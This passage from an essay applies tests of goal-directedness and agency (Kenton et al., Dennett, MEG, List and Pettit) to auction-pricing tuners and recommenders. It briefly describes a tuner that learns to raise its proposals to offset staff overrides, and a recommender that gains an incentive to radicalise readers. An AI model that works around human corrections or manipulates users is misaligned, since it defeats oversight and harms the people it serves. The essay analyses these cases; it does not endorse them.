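| The company's rules, without its tuner | Stays where it was | Fails |
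| The company's rules, with its tuner | Moves to $30 | Passes |

The bidders pass in every row. If the council switched to a first-price auction, each bidder would start bidding less than the item is worth to him. So the bidders in a fixed auction are agents, but the rules that connect them are not.

### Loops that fail the test

A thermostat passes the 1943 test but fails this one. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass.

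The clock auction fails for the same reason. If firms began to treat a high price as a sign that a licence was valuable, raising the price would draw more of them in. The auction would keep raising it anyway, because its rule is based on the assumption that higher prices drive bidders away.

Some tuned marketplaces fail too. Suppose bicycle buyers start to see a high reserve as a mark of quality, so that higher reserves now sell more bicycles. When the cautious program sells only 70 per cent, it lowers the reserve as usual, sells even fewer, and keeps lowering the reserve until it reaches zero. It has a closed loop, an objective metric and a tuner, but it still behaves like the thermostat. With its A/B tests, the company would discover that higher reserves now sell more, because it would be measuring the effect of each change instead of assuming it.

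The test therefore depends on whether a tuner learns what its settings do. Shopee's Sortify system does this only in part. It corrects its predictions against measured results, so its choice of ranking weights would change if shoppers began to respond to them differently. But its rule for raising and lowering penalties is fixed, like a thermostat's, except when its language model intervenes.

The answer also depends on the period considered. Kenton and colleagues discuss policies that a reinforcement-learning system learns in training and its makers then freeze. A frozen policy generally fails their test for agency, because it won't change if its actions start to have different effects. The training process passes, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. When Shopee staff froze a set of weights and tested them on users for seven days, the ranking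 those users saw came from a frozen policy, but the staff could still respond to the results.

### Telling an objective from a means

The test can also help identify a system's goal. Suppose a social network's tuner keeps choosing rankings that hold users for longer. Its goal may be to increase time spent, or it may be to increase advertising revenue by increasing time spent. A tuner with either goal would behave the same way in ordinary conditions, so observing it then can't show which goal it has.

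To test whether something is only a means, Kenton and colleagues propose cutting the link between it and whatever it might lead to, then checking whether the system still responds. If finding cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, for example, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, because its position was only a means to finding cheese.

For the social network, suppose the tuner chooses between a page that puts friends' posts first and one that puts short videos first. Advertisers normally pay a cent for every minute a user stays. To cut the link between time and revenue, the experimenter gets them to pay a flat monthly sum for the whole site. A flat fee per user wouldn't work, because bored users might leave and reduce revenue. After the tuner has had time to adjust, the experimenter changes which page keeps users longer.

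| Advertisers pay | Page that holds users longer | Tuner scored on revenue picks | Tuner scored on minutes picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the minute | Short videos | Short videos | Short videos |
| By the minute | Friends' posts | Friends' posts | Friends' posts |
| A flat sum | Short videos | Either page | Short videos |
| A flat sum | Friends' posts | The same page as in the row above | Friends' posts |

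With a flat sum, both pages earn the same, and the tuner scored on revenue no longer follows the users. The method assumes that a system always breaks ties the same way. Otherwise, an arbitrary switch between the two pages could look like a pursuit of minutes. A tuner scored on both revenue and minutes would still follow the users under a flat sum, correctly showing that minutes are one of its objectives.

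A further check is to cut off the effects of the system's own choice. Suppose the site still computes a ranking but shows users a random page instead. A tuner that chose rankings for their effects should then stop adjusting them to users' tastes, because its choices no longer make a difference. The council that ties its scrap-metal reserve to the published price of steel would fail this check. Its reserve would follow the steel price even if nobody saw the reserve, so the reserve isn't responding to its own effects.

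Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on a large platform. An ad-free subscription site happens to come close to one, because subscribers pay the same however much time they spend on it. But bored subscribers may cancel, so time spent still affects revenue.

The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If revenue is the real objective but isn't among them, the method labels whatever leads directly to revenue, in this case minutes, as the objective. Leaving out a further objective isn't always a mistake. YouTube trains its ranking model on a reward that stands in for long-term satisfaction. That reward is the objective of the training software on its own, but it is a means to satisfaction for a larger system that includes staff who would replace the reward if it stopped tracking satisfaction.

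### A recommender that learns from changed readers

A factor can affect a tuner's choices even when its designers have deliberately left it out of the objective. Several researchers have worried that recommendation systems push people towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict and click more. Everitt and co-authors proposed a safeguard in which the system would try to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so clicks that followed a change of opinion wouldn't count. They concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change users' opinions.

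Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model comes from. Suppose a news site predicts clicks from its records of readers who arrived with mild opinions. Those readers click on 25 of every 100 calm articles. They click on 20 of every 100 angry articles at first, and on 40 after a few weeks of angry articles have hardened their views. If half of the site's records come from each stage, the model predicts 30 clicks per 100 angry articles, so the site shows angry articles to the next mild reader. If angry articles had not changed readers' opinions, the records would show 20 clicks per 100, and the site would choose calm articles.

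So the site's choice changes with how its articles affect people, even though its objective mentions only original opinions. Under the test, this is goal-directed influence. If the site trained the model only on first visits, before any opinions had hardened, the prediction would be 20 and this dependence would disappear. The two designs look the same in a diagram unless it includes how the site learns to predict clicks.

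An auction can have the same problem. When a tuner sets a reserve to maximise the revenue predicted from past bids, its choice can depend on how bidders adapted to earlier reserves. Those reserves may have taught some bidders to hold back or driven others away, and the records of past bids reflect that changed behaviour.

### When the maker counts as part of the system

If the thermostat passes the test when its designers are included, it is hard to see what wouldn't. Even a hammer would, since its maker would have shaped it differently had they known that nails were made of glass. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermometer and its blueprint. A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of the reading finds that the blueprint is the decision and accuracy the objective. One who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer is the decision. One who leaves out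 accuracy finds that the blueprint is chosen to produce a certain thermometer. Kenton and colleagues regard all three descriptions as reasonable. A critic could reply that if the test finds a decision wherever the modeller draws the system boundary, it doesn't reveal much about the thermometer.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the analysis often has to include the process that created a system. They treat this as a discovery, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. This seems right for the fixed auction. The council's auction brings in money because officials who wanted money chose its rules, and they would have chosen different rules if the bidders had been different. But once the officials are included, both the council and the bicycle company count as goal-directed, so that verdict alone no longer distinguishes them.

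They still differ in when they adapt and in who or what does it. The council's officials could allow for the shops only before they published the reserve, or when they next looked at the accounts. The company's tuner does it while sales are going on. For someone bidding this month, the council's reserve is fixed, whereas the company's may move in response to her bid. If the cheap shops opened every spring and closed every autumn, an adjustment that took a year would be no use, while one that took a few weeks would help for most of each season.

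The two systems also differ in how they can detect a change. Under the test, a system can become aware of a change by being told or by learning from repeated trials. For the council's auction to pass, somebody has to tell the officials about the shops. The company's own sales results show that bidders are paying less, even if nobody there has heard of the shops.

These differences are matters of degree, and the test doesn't quantify them. A company that reviewed its reserves once a year would fall somewhere between the two. The theorems that guarantee the method's results also assume that agents choose the best available policy in every situation, which real tuners don't. The bicycle company's tests could miss a slight fall in bidders' values, and the reserve would then stay unchanged. A tuner that doesn't respond to a small change may still be aiming at revenue, so an experimenter would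 need to make large changes before drawing any conclusion.

The method also has trouble counting agents that share an objective. In one of the paper's examples, a robot and the human it helps have the same goal, and the method wrongly merges them into one agent. If a company's staff and its tuning software were both working to raise revenue, the test could show that something in the marketplace was adapting to raise revenue, but not whether it was one agent or several.

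## Does assuming a goal help to predict what a marketplace does?

The causal test only separates systems that adapt their policy from those that don't. Another approach, based on prediction, allows for degrees. Suppose two people forecast a bicycle marketplace's reserve prices, and only one assumes that the marketplace pursues revenue. If that assumption improves her forecasts, the improvement is evidence of a goal, and a bigger improvement is stronger evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea, and researchers have since turned it into formulas that apply to both auctions and animals.

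### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing works as designed, so anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The forecaster works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett had already defined "intentional systems", the things whose behavior this strategy can predict, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* he argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way, reliably and in detail.

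Once the cheap shops open, a $30 reserve earns the most at the company that auctions bicycles for several hundred councils. A forecaster who assumes that the company's tuner pursues revenue will predict that reserve, without needing to know whether an analyst, a series of A/B tests or a bandit algorithm sets it. If it is the bandit algorithm that strayed back to $50 in its sixth week, her forecast is wrong in six of the first 20 weeks and right from then on. Someone who knew the algorithm's update rule and starting estimates could use the design stance to predict the reserve correctly every week.

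If the shops close again, though, she will predict that the reserve returns to $50, but this algorithm will stay at $30 because it never explores. She would then do better to assume that the reserve never changes.

Assuming a goal doesn't help when we already know what something will do and invent the goal to match. Dennett's example is a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett rules the lectern out because we already knew that. The council's auction, with its $50 reserve, is much like the lectern. Saying that it wants a $50 reserve predicts the reserve perfectly but adds nothing to the knowledge that nobody is changing it.

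Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict share prices by tracking particles. He thinks they would still miss that there are countless ways of ordering 500 shares in General Motors, and that the market carries on in the same way whichever one a broker uses. Google's ad auctions had a similar pattern. Squashing, format pricing and random swapping work quite differently, and an observer who assumed only that the company sought revenue could not have guessed which one it would adjust next. But she could have guessed that prices would rise where tests showed that advertisers would accept the increase.

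### An agent or a device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether a system's behaviour is better explained by treating it as a device or as an agent. An observer records the system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A device explanation is a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right", and an agent explanation is a goal together with some rate of error. The observer starts with even odds between the families and divides each family's share among its members. She then updates the odds with Bayes' rule, which favours whichever family gave the observed behaviour the higher probability.

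They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon, and the device family had more than 100 trillion possible tables. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were over 200 million to one in favour of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because so few routes lead there. One that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

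The same method works on reserve prices. Suppose the bicycles' top value is $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100 in five successive seasons, and the reserve can be $30, $35, $40, $45 or $50. The observer sees reserves of $30, $35, $40, $45 and $50, which earn the most each time. Only one of the 3,125 tables that assign a reserve to each top value fits, so this record had a 1 in 3,125 chance under the device family. If the agent family contains two goals, revenue and number of sales, the revenue goal fits exactly, and the record had a 1 in 2 chance under that family. The odds are more than 1,500 to one in favour of an agent.

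But "set the reserve at half the top value" is also a very simple device. If the observer had thought of that formula and given it half of the device family's share, the odds would be about even. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the same "knife edge" because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior assumptions and call the resulting probability subjective.

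Describing a system as an agent works better when its mechanism is complicated and its goal is simple. One example is the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the position alone, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description. It is similarly tempting to describe a ranking model with millions of weights by its goal.

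### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare a goal with chance instead of with a family of devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

This needs a model of imperfect pursuit, since a system may have a goal and often miss it. For each average level of success that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond how well the system does. For a single choice, this works out as

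chance of choosing an option = e^(β × U) ÷ the sum of e^(β × U) over all the options,

where U is the option's expected success and β measures how closely the choices follow the goal. If β is zero, the model chooses at random. As β rises, the better options become more likely, and a negative β favours the worse ones. The score is then

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(chance the model gave to the actual choice) − log(1 ÷ number of options)],

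using natural logarithms. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model predicts a move towards the cheese with the same probability, so the average log chance is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does one that always runs left, because it reaches the cheese exactly half the time.

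### Scoring a bicycle auction

Now suppose the bicycles' top value is $100 in good seasons and $60 in cheap-shop seasons, the two equally likely, and the reserve is either $30 or $50. The table repeats the expected revenue from two bidders and adds the choices of a model with β = 0.153.

| Season | Revenue at $30 | Revenue at $50 | Model's chance of $30 | Model's chance of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
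| Good | $38.73 | $41.67 | 39% | 61% |
| Cheap-shop | $25.00 | $15.37 | 81% | 19% |

A tuned marketplace that always picks the better reserve matches a model with an infinite β, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of revenue. An auction fixed at $30 has the worse reserve in good seasons and the better one in cheap-shop seasons. The model in the table fits this auction best, and the auction's score is the average of log(0.39 ÷ 0.5) and log(0.81 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.12.

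Like the mouse that always runs left, this auction doesn't respond to anything, but it scores above zero because the stakes are uneven. Choosing $30 loses $2.93 in a good season and gains $9.63 in a cheap-shop season, so an agent that pursued revenue only weakly would choose $30 more often than not.

An auction fixed at $50 also scores 0.12, although it earns less than random choice. The model that fits it best has β = −0.153, which swaps the two percentages in each row. That model predicts $50 in 39 per cent of good seasons and 81 per cent of cheap-shop seasons, so the calculation is the same as before.

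MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and that reliable failure is as unlikely to be an accident as reliable success. They also describe a signed version of the score, which is negative for any system that does worse than random choice. The signed version gives the $50 auction −0.12. It makes more sense for marketplaces, because few people would say that the $50 auction pursues revenue as much as the $30 one does.

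### Revenue or sales?

The same behaviour can be scored against a different goal, such as selling as many bicycles as possible. The scores in the table are unsigned.

| Marketplace | Average revenue | Bicycles sold | Score for revenue | Score for number of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the reserve that earns more | $33.33 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Fixed at $30 | $31.87 | 83% | 0.12 | 0.69 |
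| Picks at random | $30.19 | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed at $50 | $28.52 | 53% | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The measure clearly separates the two goals for the tuned marketplace. But it also gives an auction fixed at $30 the maximum score for pursuing sales, because the lower reserve always sells more bicycles. The auction would get this score even if nobody had cared about sales, and it would fail the causal test.

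Much of this comes from the short menu of reserves. When the menu also includes a $10 reserve, which sells even more bicycles, the auction fixed at $30 scores only 0.03 for sales, where the maximum for three options is 1.10. The tuned marketplace still scores 1.10 for revenue, because a $10 reserve never earns the most.

The score also depends on the mix of seasons. If nine seasons in ten were cheap-shop seasons, the auction fixed at $30 would score 0.53 for revenue instead of 0.12. MacDermott and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation of the measure. They suggest that changing a system's circumstances, as the causal test does, may help to distinguish its true goals from those that only happen to fit its behavior.

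Sometimes two goals can't be told apart from the records. In cheap-shop seasons alone, with only the $30 and $50 reserves available, $30 both earns more and sells more, so a marketplace that chooses it scores 0.69 for either goal. Adding the $10 reserve would make it possible to tell the goals apart again.

A tuner that aims to sell exactly three bicycles in four is harder to distinguish from the revenue tuner. With two bidders and evenly spread values, the reserve that earns the most is always half the top value, which always sells three bicycles in four. The two tuners would set identical reserves however the top value changed, even if they could choose any reserve. An observer could tell them apart only if something else changed. If a third bidder joined every sale, the revenue tuner would stay at half the top value, while the other would raise the reserve to 63 per cent of it.

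### How much is in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures can't be objective because they capture only the fit between a system and someone's model of it. The bicycle example gives this argument some support, since the same auction, fixed at $30, scored from 0.03 to 0.69 depending on the goal, the menu and the mix of seasons.

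One of their arguments is that people can describe a goal more or less specifically. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. A marketplace's goal could likewise be revenue, revenue this quarter, or as much revenue as it can get without a public outcry. Google's small price rises fit the last description better than the first, but a more specific description might fit even better.

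MacDermott and colleagues computed the best route through a grid with a cliff along one side. When they widened the goal area from one square to four, the route's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a bigger target is easier to reach by accident. When a program instead searched for whichever goal fitted the route best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The route always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal explained it better. The method can show whether a coarse or a fine goal fits better, but only among the goals that the researcher lets the program consider.

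That choice has to exclude some goals from the start. If "keep the reserve at $50" were allowed as a goal, the council's auction would score perfectly on it, just as the lectern would on the goal of staying where it is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the outcomes of a system's choices, not the choices themselves.

### When the environment contains other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculation fails when several agents respond to one another. They imagine two mice that can smell the cheese, see each other's decisions and move at the same moment. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the diagram of causes contains a loop, which the formula doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to resolve the loop, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the researcher must first assume whether the mice are competing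 or cooperating.

Other agents could make this a serious problem in a marketplace, but they don't in a single second-price sale, because honest bidding is best whatever the reserve and whatever anyone else bids. The observer can therefore treat them as varying but independent conditions, and the revenue figures in the table hold.

The problem arises in practice once bidders respond to the tuner. Suppose that in good seasons they bid only 60 per cent of what a bicycle is worth to them, to keep the reserve low. The tuner then classes every season as a cheap-shop season and always sets the reserve at $30. An observer who used the honest-bidding figures would score it at 0.12 for revenue, the same as an auction that nobody tunes. An observer who knew how the bidders were behaving would score it at 0.69, because $30 is the best reserve against those bids. The scores differ only because the observers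 make different assumptions about how the bidders behave.

Such disagreements matter even more when two tuners compete. In the kettle example from the Amazon case, a price of $22 looks like the pursuit of profit if the rival's software will copy it, and like a mistake if it won't. An observer can easily account for software that always copies, because its rule never changes. If the rival's software is also learning, its rule depends on Amazon's, and the observer has to assume what the two will settle on before she can compute a score for either.

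MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the measure from observation alone, because computing it requires trying other policies in the same environment and seeing what they achieve. A platform can do this with A/B tests, but its advertisers mostly can't.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as one tool among several, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The assumptions are easy to state and roughly true for a sealed-bid auction with many bidders, but they largely determine the result for two pricing programs that learn from each other.

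### What a realist would still ask for

An instrumentalist, who treats goals as tools for prediction, can accept that the observer chooses the model but deny that the result is a matter of opinion. Dennett says that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) goes further than Dennett does, because it reads the stance as claiming that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

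*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be described more briefly than by a complete list. Listing the bandit algorithm's reserve for each of 52 weeks, with three possible reserves, takes about 82 bits. "Always $30", followed by the six exceptions, takes fewer than 40, so those weeks contain a real pattern, but it is a pattern of $30 reserves. A goal of revenue would belong in the description only if it also covered seasons when a different reserve was best.

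Dennett accepts that two interpretations may fit a person about equally well, and he regards that as an objective fact too. If a tuner always sells three bicycles in four and earns the most revenue by doing so, we can describe its goal as either the sales rate or the revenue. On this view, there need be no further fact about which goal is the real one, unless the two descriptions lead to different predictions in some other circumstances.

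A realist wants to know which goal produces the behaviour, and so wants to look inside the system. Dennett's criterion in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) does not require this, because a system can qualify as having a goal "whatever its innards". Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids explaining how patterns relate to the physical levels beneath them.

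The realist can often tell which goal a tuned marketplace pursues, because somebody wrote down the objective metric. A program that compares revenue figures is a revenue tuner even if it sets the same reserves as a program that compares sales rates. The instrumentalist can welcome this evidence too, because the code lets him predict what each program would do if a third bidder arrived. The two disagree only about systems that differ inside but would behave alike in every possible circumstance.

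Examining a system's internals is less informative when the system has learned its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. Xu and Rivera had more success with language models. Their classifier could tell from the models' internal activity whether training had rewarded them on a few words at a time or on all of them. However, this only distinguishes styles of training and doesn't identify any particular goal.

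Philosophers have also proposed tests that demand more than successful prediction but don't require examining a system's internal workings. Dennett himself notes that a simple thermostat's control unit could regulate a water tank or a train's speed just as well, so its states are hardly about temperature. A device that could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the weather-stripping would be much harder to adapt to another job, and he thinks there would be a stronger case for saying it has beliefs about the room. The cautious program that keeps bicycle sales at 80 per cent is like the simple thermostat, since with little alteration it could keep a water tank 80 per cent full. A tuner that also tracked shop openings, the season and the number of bidders would be harder to adapt.

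Bennett proposes a "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many signals, and a physiological account is unlikely to find anything that only those behaviours share. The goal of getting food unites them. The cautious program doesn't need a goal to unite its behaviour, because a single formula covers everything it does. Google's squashing, format pricing and random swapping have no formula in common, but they are united by the fact that each could raise the price of an advertisement.

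## Is a tuned marketplace an agent, or a part of the company that runs it?

The aim of raising revenue makes sense of Google's squashing, format pricing and random swapping, but that aim might belong to the software, the team that adjusts it, or the company as a whole. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by List, builds on an account he developed with Philip Pettit of when an organised group is itself an agent, over and above the people in it. Their motivating example of an agent was a robot, so the account can also apply to a marketplace.

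### Beliefs, goals and actions

List sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that motivate it, which serve as its desires or goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, if someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it, the belief and the desire together explain the trip.

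The bandit algorithm that set reserves for the bicycle company fits this pattern. Its estimates of what each reserve earns represent the state of the market. Its rule of using the reserve with the highest estimate supplies the goal, and changing the reserve is the action. Like beliefs, the estimates can be false, and in its sixth week the algorithm returned to a $50 reserve because of an outdated estimate. In search advertising, predictions of bids and clicks play the same role as these estimates.

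The council's auction fails the conditions, because nothing in it changes when the bidders do.

On a generous reading, even the cautious program meets all three conditions. It registers the share of bicycles sold, has a target of 80 per cent and moves the reserve to close the gap. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, requires more. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but he finds it implausible to call it an agent because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. He argues that an agent needs "purposive flexibility", the capacity to pursue its goals across a significant variety of situations by adjusting what it does in each. His example is a robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. It must register each object's size, shape and distance, and move and grip accordingly. It counts as an agent even though it has one goal and may sometimes knock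 a glass off the edge.

The cautious program is closer to the sunflower, and a tuner that runs A/B tests is closer to the robot. The tuner would find a good reserve if shops opened or closed, if more bidders came, or even if buyers began to treat a high reserve as a sign of quality, a change that sends the cautious program's reserve to zero.

But the tuner can handle only some new circumstances. Pettit contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing in how they are organised determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. A company has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, so what it would do is usually determined. If the bicycles' top value rose to $80, the tuner would move the reserve to $40. But if the councils started sending scooters, nothing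 in the software would determine whether to auction them, rent them out or send them back.

### What the software cannot decide

The tuner cannot revise its objective metric either. The company's directors might decide that scrapping bicycles is wasteful and start repairing them, but the software would go on comparing revenue per bicycle. Even YouTube's system, which can rewrite its ranking model's reward, is evaluated by metrics that people supplied. On Pettit's account, the tuner can still be an agent, because an agent's goals may be fixed. An agent may also have few settings to change, as long as those few serve its goal in varied situations.

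A tuner and a company differ more in how they handle conflicting aims. Suppose the councils demand that four in five bicycles sell and that the average bicycle bring in at least $24.90. With the cheap shops open, selling four in five requires a reserve of at most $26.83, and earning $24.90 requires one of about $27.50 or more, so no reserve meets both demands. The software can apply a rule for such cases if someone has written one, as Shopee's Sortify does when it raises the penalty for breaking a limit, but it cannot work out which demand the company should try to renegotiate.

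A company can do that, but Pettit shows that voting on each question separately may not be enough. Suppose three directors vote on whether to promise the councils less scrap, whether to promise them more money, and whether to promise both.

| Director | Promise less scrap? | Promise more money? | Promise both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operations | Yes | No | No |
| Finance | No | Yes | No |
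| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority votes for each promise and against making both. Pettit suggests treating every result as a straw vote. The directors check it against earlier votes, and if they find a contradiction, they discuss which of the votes to reject. Their decision must differ from the majority's view on at least one question. The members therefore construct the company's position, which can't be found by counting their opinions on each question.

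A company can also commit itself to a position. Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from pledging it. Someone who only reports an intention can later say that they misread their own mind or changed it, while someone who pledges gives up both excuses. The bicycle company could pledge that no bidder's bids will affect the reserve that bidder faces. If the dealer who hides his values believed this, he would no longer have a reason to hide them. The algorithm can forecast a $30 reserve for next week, but it breaks no promise if the reserve turns out to be $40. If the company publishes the forecast as a guarantee, the company has made the promise, not the software.

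### Three places to draw the boundary

One view is that the tuner is an instrument and only the company is an agent. Pettit describes a form of arm's-length control in which a group's leaders may let standard routines govern its adjustments, watch from the background, and step in if problems arise. Companies run tuners in much this way, which supports the view. List adds that some AI systems with limited capacities might best be seen as "advanced tools". The law also treats the company as the one that acts. For example, the U.S. government sued Google over how it priced its ads.

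However, Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects the similar idea that a group's agency really belongs to some distinct individual or set of individuals. Anyone who agrees with him needs a reason to say that the tuner's agency really belongs to the company. He gives one in his later paper. When everyone in a group simply follows a dictator, he says, we might see no group agent, only one person whose power has grown because others carry out his wishes. The tuner likewise gets its goal from the company.

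Another view is that the company, the tuner and the rules form a single agent. Without the tuner, the company would know little about its own market. Probably no one at Yahoo! had an opinion about most of the keywords in its reserve-price experiment, so any belief the company had about the value of a click on an obscure keyword was in the tuner's estimates. The ranking and pricing rules are how the company acts in each auction. List describes group agents as AI systems whose "hardware" is social, made of people and their organisation instead of electronics. He expects new technology to blur the line between group agents and AI systems. A company that follows its market through software and sets its policy in meetings would be a mixture of the two.

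This view is harder to defend when the tuner's metric leaves out something the company cares about. For example, a tuner that compared only revenue would have given no weight to Yahoo!'s wish to apply the same rule to all advertisers on a keyword.

On the remaining view, the tuner is a small agent inside the company. One agent can be part of another, as an ant is part of a colony that itself acts like an agent. The tuner has its own estimates and its own goal, and it can adapt to the company's staff in the same way as it adapts to the bidders. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose choices a person can override, and find that it generally does better if it takes the overriding into account. Suppose the staff think the tuner is too aggressive and cut every reserve it proposes by $5. A proposal of $30 then gives a live reserve of $25, which earns $24.63, and a proposal of $35 gives a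 live reserve of $30, which earns $25.00. With enough sales, a tuner scored on live revenue would learn to propose $35.

Calling the tuner an agent need not shift blame onto it. List uses the term "merely minimal agent" for something that can act in some way but that people do not treat as responsible for its actions. A tuner could be an agent in that sense while the company was responsible for the tuner's actions.

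### An actor and its critic

An example from Kenton and colleagues helps to show how these views are related. In reinforcement learning, an actor-critic system divides the work between two components. The critic predicts the reward that each action would bring, and the actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. For the bicycles, the critic would predict the revenue at each reserve, and the actor would pick the reserve with the highest prediction. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's score depends only on accuracy:

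critic's score = −(actual revenue − predicted revenue)².

Suppose the reserve can be $30 or $50, and the system tries both often enough for the critic to learn what each earns.

| Situation | Prediction for $30 | Prediction for $50 | Actor sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheap shops open | $38.73 | $41.67 | $50 |
| Afterwards, once the critic has relearned | $25.00 | $15.37 | $30 |
| Afterwards, if someone freezes the critic's predictions | $38.73 | $41.67 | $50 |

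The last row shows that the actor responds to the predictions, not directly to the bidders. Neither component has revenue as its objective. The critic gets a perfect score for predicting $15.37 if the bicycle brings in $15.37, and the actor gets a high score for picking a reserve with a high prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. But together they steer towards revenue, since they move the reserve from $50 to $30 when the bidders change.

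Kenton and colleagues accept two diagrams of this system. The detailed one shows two agents with different objectives. The coarser one leaves out the critic's advice and shows one agent that chooses the action and aims at the reward. They reject a third diagram, which treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery, because it wrongly implies that the system is only trying to predict accurately and has no incentive to influence the reward.

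A platform could make the same mistake about itself by drawing the system boundary around its prediction software. It might say, perhaps correctly, that the software only predicts what advertisers will pay and isn't trying to raise prices. But if another program or an employee always sets the reserve that the software rates highest, the combination is aiming at revenue, even if the employee cares only about following the recommendation.

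The single-agent view and the inner-agent view may therefore both be right, as a coarse and a detailed description of the same system. Some boundaries are still better than others. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds any agents at all. One reason to prefer one boundary over another is that it gives better predictions, and the two descriptions can differ in how well they predict the system's behavior when something unexpected happens.

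### Three shocks

Suppose the cheap shops are open, and the bicycle company's tuner has settled on a $30 reserve and compares the revenue recorded at the time of sale. The table gives three invented shocks.

| Shock | Average revenue the tuner records | What the tuner does | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law fines sellers $10 for each bicycle they offer with a reserve above $20 | $25.00 at $30, as before | Stays at $30 | Limit the reserve to $20 |
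| Thieves with stolen cards bid $100 in every sale | $42.50 at $30, $51.57 at $50 | Raises the reserve to $50 | Verify payment before handing over a bicycle |
| A rival site opens and takes half the bidders, leaving one per sale | $15.00 at $30 | Stays at $30 | Advertise, or merge with the rival |

The law doesn't affect the tuner because its revenue figures don't include the fines. If the staff subtracted the fines, a $30 reserve would earn $15.00 and a $20 reserve would earn $23.70. The tuner would then move to $20 and comply with the law without representing it.

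The thieves win every sale, so the price is the larger of the reserve and the highest honest bid, and a higher reserve brings in more revenue. Weeks later, the banks reverse the payments. Counting the reversals would stop the tuner from raising the reserve, but revenue would then be zero at every reserve, so the only remedies are outside the tuner's settings.

The rival costs the company $10 a bicycle, but the best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. The tuner would test $20 and $40, find that each earned $13.33, and keep $30. If bidders chose between the sites by comparing reserves, a lower reserve might win some of them back, and a long enough experiment could reveal this. Advertising is not among the tuner's settings, so none of its experiments could lead it to advertise.

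In each case the company can do something the tuner cannot. But the company has limits too, and Pettit says there is a fact about what a group would do only in situations it is organised to handle. If a law barred private firms from selling council property, the directors might find another business or close the company. They would still have far more options than the tuner, because they can change the goal, hire people and redesign the software.

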